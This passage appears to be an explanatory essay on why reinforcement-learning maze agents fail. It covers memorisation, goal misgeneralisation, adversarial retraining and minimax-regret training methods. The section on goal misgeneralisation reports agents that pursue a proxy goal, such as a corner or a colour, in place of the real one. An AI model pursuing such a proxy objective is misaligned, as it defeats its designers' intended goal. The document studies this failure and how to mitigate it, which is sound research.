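Agents can also fail in new mazes because they have memorised the ones they trained on. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small grid mazes where agents gain points for collecting some objects and lose points for collecting others. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator. All the agents reached the best possible score on their training mazes, but those trained on only 10 did badly in new ones.

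The researchers then gave each object in the training mazes a 50% chance of having its value reversed, so no rule an agent learned would help it in a new maze. Agents trained on a few mazes still scored close to the maximum on them, which they could only do by memorising which objects were good. Adding randomness, such as a random starting position or a chance that the agent repeats its last action, did not reliably prevent or reveal this memorisation.

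Memorisation is unlikely to explain why DeepMind's agents failed. Testing the agents of Zhang and colleagues on new random mazes is enough to reveal that they memorised, but DeepMind's agents did well in random mazes and failed only in mazes that the search built.

*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* is more relevant, because it tests whether agents use what they have seen of a maze. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and went back to a starting point in the same maze, where the goal had not moved. The researchers divided the time the agent took to find the goal the first time by its average time on later attempts. A ratio above 1 means the agent got faster once it had found the goal.

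Agents that trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, generally had a ratio above 1. For agents that trained on 1,000 mazes, the researchers found no evidence in 100 unseen mazes that they remembered the way. The ratio was also close to 1 in ten of the training mazes, so unfamiliar layouts do not fully explain this. Increasing the number of training mazes from 10 to 100 raised the average reward, but increasing it further to 1,000 did not.

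An agent can evidently collect a fair amount of reward by exploring, without remembering much about the maze. If DeepMind's agents also relied on exploration habits, they could have had no other way to navigate a layout where those habits failed. This explanation is tentative, since the two studies may have used quite different agents.

### Lost, or heading for the wrong place

An agent that never reaches the goal may be lost, or it may be navigating well towards something else. If the training mazes always had the goal in the top right corner, an agent could learn to go to that corner instead of looking for the goal, and score just as well in training. In a maze with the goal elsewhere, it would travel efficiently to the corner and score zero. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

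Real agents behaved similarly in a maze game called Procgen Maze. When they had to choose between an object with the colour of their usual goal and one with its shape, they seemed to prefer the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game and ran them for over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through a specific colour channel, one of the red, green and blue values that make up a pixel.

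A search for low scores can find both agents that get lost and agents that pursue the wrong goal, but it can't distinguish them because both score zero. A researcher has to look at the agent's route. A lost agent might go round in circles or keep returning to the same dead end. An agent with the wrong goal would go directly to some other place, or see the real goal and walk past it. As a further check, the researcher could move the goal to the place where the agent ends up. Ruderman and colleagues write of a failure to generalise, which could mean either kind of failure.

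The retraining an agent needs depends on why it fails. If it gets lost, it needs practice in the layouts that confuse it. If it heads for the corner, practising in new layouts may not help unless some of them put the goal elsewhere.

### Adding the failures to the training set

The abstract that Ruderman and colleagues submitted to ICLR's main programme mentions "initial results on enriching training with settings causing failure". The workshop abstract omits these results and ends with the hope that finding failures automatically will help researchers build more robust agents. Neither abstract says how many mazes they added to training, how the agents scored afterwards, or what any new search found.

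Training on the failing mazes might help because ordinary training barely rewards solving them. Suppose an agent fails on one maze in a million, and scores run from 0 to 1. Learning to solve those mazes would raise its average score by at most 0.000001. If they made up 10% of the training episodes, solving them would raise the average by up to 0.1.

The proportion of added mazes matters a great deal, because the larger incentive to solve them can also make the agent worse in ordinary mazes. With this mixture, solving the failing mazes would raise the agent's training score even if it lost up to 0.11 points in each ordinary maze, since 0.9 × 0.11 is just under 0.1.

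Everett and colleagues, who cite the maze study as an example of worst-case evaluation, do report numbers for a similar experiment in their racing game. They used their search to collect tracks on which their agent crashed more than half the time, then trained new agents only on those tracks. On random tracks, the crash rate fell from 11% to 4%, but the reward fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly.

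This is good evidence that training on hard tracks can make an agent safer on average. It is only weak evidence about the worst case, because the researchers do not report a new search against the retrained agents. Slower driving probably prevents many kinds of crash, but moving slowly doesn't help an agent that is lost in a maze. Everett was also the sole author of *Towards Improved Agent Robustness Against Adversarial Environments*, one of the workshop's accepted papers.

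In their resource-gathering game, Everett and colleagues changed the training worlds in the opposite direction. One of the four agents could fire a beam that temporarily removed others from play. The researchers trained new agents only in worlds where the beam had hit nobody throughout an episode, typically because walls separated the armed agent from the rest. When they tested these agents in random worlds, a measure of conflict fell from 0.51 to 0.05. The armed agent had never learned that firing the beam would earn it more resources. The suspected bias in the maze generator would work the same way, except that nobody chose it and the missing skill was useful.

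### Why new failures can remain

Good scores on the added mazes are weak evidence that the training helped, because an agent can memorise them, as the agents of Zhang and colleagues did with random rewards. A researcher should keep some of the failing mazes out of training and use them for testing. But those mazes came from the same search against the same old agent, and may all exploit one weakness. The researcher should therefore also run a new search against the retrained agent, with at least as large a budget as the first. Even if that search finds nothing, it may have missed some failures.

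Retraining an agent against one attack can leave it vulnerable to a different kind. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes Gleave's experiments, in which one simulated robot learns to make another fail. The researchers trained the victims further against a known adversary, then trained a new adversary that beat the retrained victims. The new adversary physically interfered with its victim, which the earlier one had not needed to do. The researchers took this as a sign that repeated rounds of training might protect against a range of adversaries. The change in tactics suggests that the first round blocked one kind of attack, but it does not show how many other kinds remain.

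Simple versions of adversarial training can also make training unstable and lower the agent's performance, according to earlier findings cited in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023). One possible reason is that an agent that scores zero in every training maze has no successes to learn from. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, begins with supervised learning, in which the agent learns from examples of what to do. This stage is meant to stop the agent from failing catastrophically before the adversarial stage begins.

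Other remedies do not depend on a list of known failures. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied agents in simple grid worlds that performed almost optimally in 1,000 training worlds but did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new ones. The researchers combined several networks, using disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, and trained a classifier to recognise dangerous actions. These changes made catastrophes much less common but did not eliminate them.

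Kohli and colleagues describe training image classifiers with the ranges from interval bound propagation. They penalise the network according to the worst output that the ranges allow, instead of training it on particular altered images. This lowered the provable error rate, meaning the highest error rate that any permitted attack could cause, on two standard image sets. Such training covers a whole class of changes at once, but it requires useful bounds, which are much harder to compute for an agent in a maze.

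### From the lowest score to regret

Suppose that an adversary builds new mazes throughout training, and that it earns a reward whenever the agent scores badly. The easiest way for it to succeed is to wall off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing about navigation. An adversary that earns its reward from regret has no such incentive, as the scores in these three invented mazes show:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
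|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very large maze | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Simple maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An adversary that maximizes regret will choose the simple maze, where the agent has the most to learn, over the one with the goal walled off. Minimizing the agent's score would not favor the simple maze.

A path-finding check would remove the unsolvable maze but wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the agent improves and scores 0.3 in the simple maze. Its lowest score is now in the very large maze, where even a perfect player would get only 0.2. Regret is still higher in the simple maze, at 0.7 compared with 0.1 in the very large one.

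Training on this principle aims for minimax regret. Write J\*(m) for the best possible score in maze m and J(m) for the agent's score. The aim is to find the agent for which the largest value of

J\*(m) − J(m)

over all mazes in the allowed set M is as small as possible. If some agent can get the best possible score in every maze in M, its largest regret is zero. Any agent that achieves minimax regret must then also have zero regret everywhere, so it gets the best possible score in every maze, however rare. Maximising the lowest score gives no such guarantee if M contains even one unsolvable maze.

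Sometimes no agent can achieve zero regret. For example, two mazes might look identical from the start, with the goal at the end of the left corridor in one and the right corridor in the other, and the agent might have time to try only one corridor. The best possible score is 1 in both mazes, but an agent that cannot tell them apart can do no better than choose at random, which gives it an expected regret of 0.5 in each. An adversary that searches for regret may keep building these two mazes even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

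PAIRED used regret in 2020 with three networks. One builds mazes, and the other two, the agent in training and an antagonist, try to solve them. The builder's reward is the antagonist's score minus the agent's. As the agent learns to solve the builder's mazes, the builder has to find new ones that only the antagonist can solve. ACCEL, the later method that makes small edits to mazes, also uses estimates of regret to decide which mazes to keep.

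Choosing training mazes by regret can also help against goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the goal is in the top right corner in all but one of every 10,000 training mazes. If an agent always goes to that corner, its average score falls by only 0.0001, but its regret in the exceptional maze is 1, so an adversary looking for regret would keep choosing mazes of that kind. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for an idealised form of minimax-regret training, but finds that some failures remain in practice. Practical methods have to estimate regret and search for the mazes where it is high, and either step can go wrong.

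An agent that keeps training on its latest failures may also forget how to handle earlier mazes. *COvolve* (2026) addresses this by keeping a mixture of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Suppose one policy always succeeds in dense mazes and always fails in open ones, while a newer policy does the reverse. If the new policy replaced the old one, the agent would always fail in dense mazes. Picking one of the two at random before each episode would give it a 50% success rate in both kinds.
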